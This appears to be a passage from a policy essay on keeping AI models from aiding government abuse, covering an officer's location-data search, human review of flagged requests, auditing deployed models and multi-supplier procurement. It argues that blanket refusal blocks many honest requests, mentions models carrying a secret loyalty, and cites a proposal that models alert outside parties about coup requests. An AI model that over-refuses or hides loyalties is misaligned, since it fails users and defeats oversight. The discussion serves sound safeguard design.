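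A model often can't tell whether an order is legal, even if its developer is honest and has good rules. For example, an intelligence officer might give a model a database of phone locations and app records bought from a data broker. The officer says the agency is looking for a spy and asks which people have both attended meetings at an opposition legislator's office and visited a certain foreign embassy.

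If an officer asks an AI model to search location data for a spy who has met a legislator, the request could be part of an honest investigation or a way to list the legislator's contacts. The model has no information about whether there is any evidence of a spy, whether a judge has approved the search, or who will receive the list. In 2018 the Supreme Court generally required a warrant to obtain detailed location records from phone companies, but lawyers disagree about whether that covers data the government buys. A rule to follow the law therefore doesn't settle whether the model should comply. A rule against serving partisan interests fits the danger better, but applying it requires knowing the officer's purpose.

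A human analyst might not know it either, but would have more chances to find out, such as hearing colleagues joke about the legislator or noticing a month later that the names had reached a campaign office. A model may see only one request. Some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, so Forethought recommends keeping records and reviewing them later.

The model could prompt the officer for a court order and check that its wording covers the search, but it could not detect whether the officer had lied to get the order. It could start with a narrower task, such as finding visitors to the embassy without sorting them by political contacts. Or it could pass the request to a human reviewer.

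Having a person review flagged requests is often better than refusing them automatically. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sensitive requests are abusive, and a model flags 90 percent of the abusive ones and 5 percent of the honest ones. It would flag 90 abusive requests and 495 honest ones. Refusing them all would block more than five honest requests for every abusive one, and officials would soon demand a model without the refusal rule. A reviewer could sort through the 585 flagged requests, though one who answered to the minister might approve them all. Forethought goes further and suggests that models should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

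### Auditors, repairs and competing suppliers

Auditors who test a model before a government buys it can't be sure that the government will run the same version. An auditor could use Forethought's digital fingerprints to check that the model in use is identical to the one that passed the tests. The auditor would also need records of what officials asked the model to do, since an ordinary model can still summarise stolen messages. Courts and legislators of all parties should have a legal right to the auditor's findings, so that their access doesn't depend on an agency agreeing to meet them.

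The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. Trump's June order instead relied partly on CISA, which had lost a third of its staff. A government can weaken a safeguard that depends on an agency by cutting the agency's staff, without repealing anything.

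Repairing systems early depends less on anyone's good behaviour than some other safeguards do. Forethought recommends giving strong cyber models first to the people who secure critical systems, and having several parties monitor their use in case someone exploits a flaw instead of fixing it. Project Glasswing took a similar approach. To protect democratic institutions, early access should extend to courts, election offices, opposition parties and small newspapers, which may need money and technicians as well as a model. Repairs also have to continue as new models appear. Election offices still need ballot audits, even if their computers appear secure.

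Forethought recommends buying AI for military systems from several companies, because one company's models can then check another's, and a secret loyalty or flaw shared by one company's models does not affect every system. The serious drawback is that a government with several suppliers can look for one that will accept its terms. If each of four companies independently has a 60 percent chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance, the chance that all four refuse is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, compared with 60 percent if there is only one possible supplier.

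A government that uses several suppliers is therefore harder for any one company to betray, but it can also escape a company's limits more easily. A legislature could solve that problem by banning mass domestic surveillance for every supplier and agency. This would also meet AFPI's objection, because elected officials would have set the limit.
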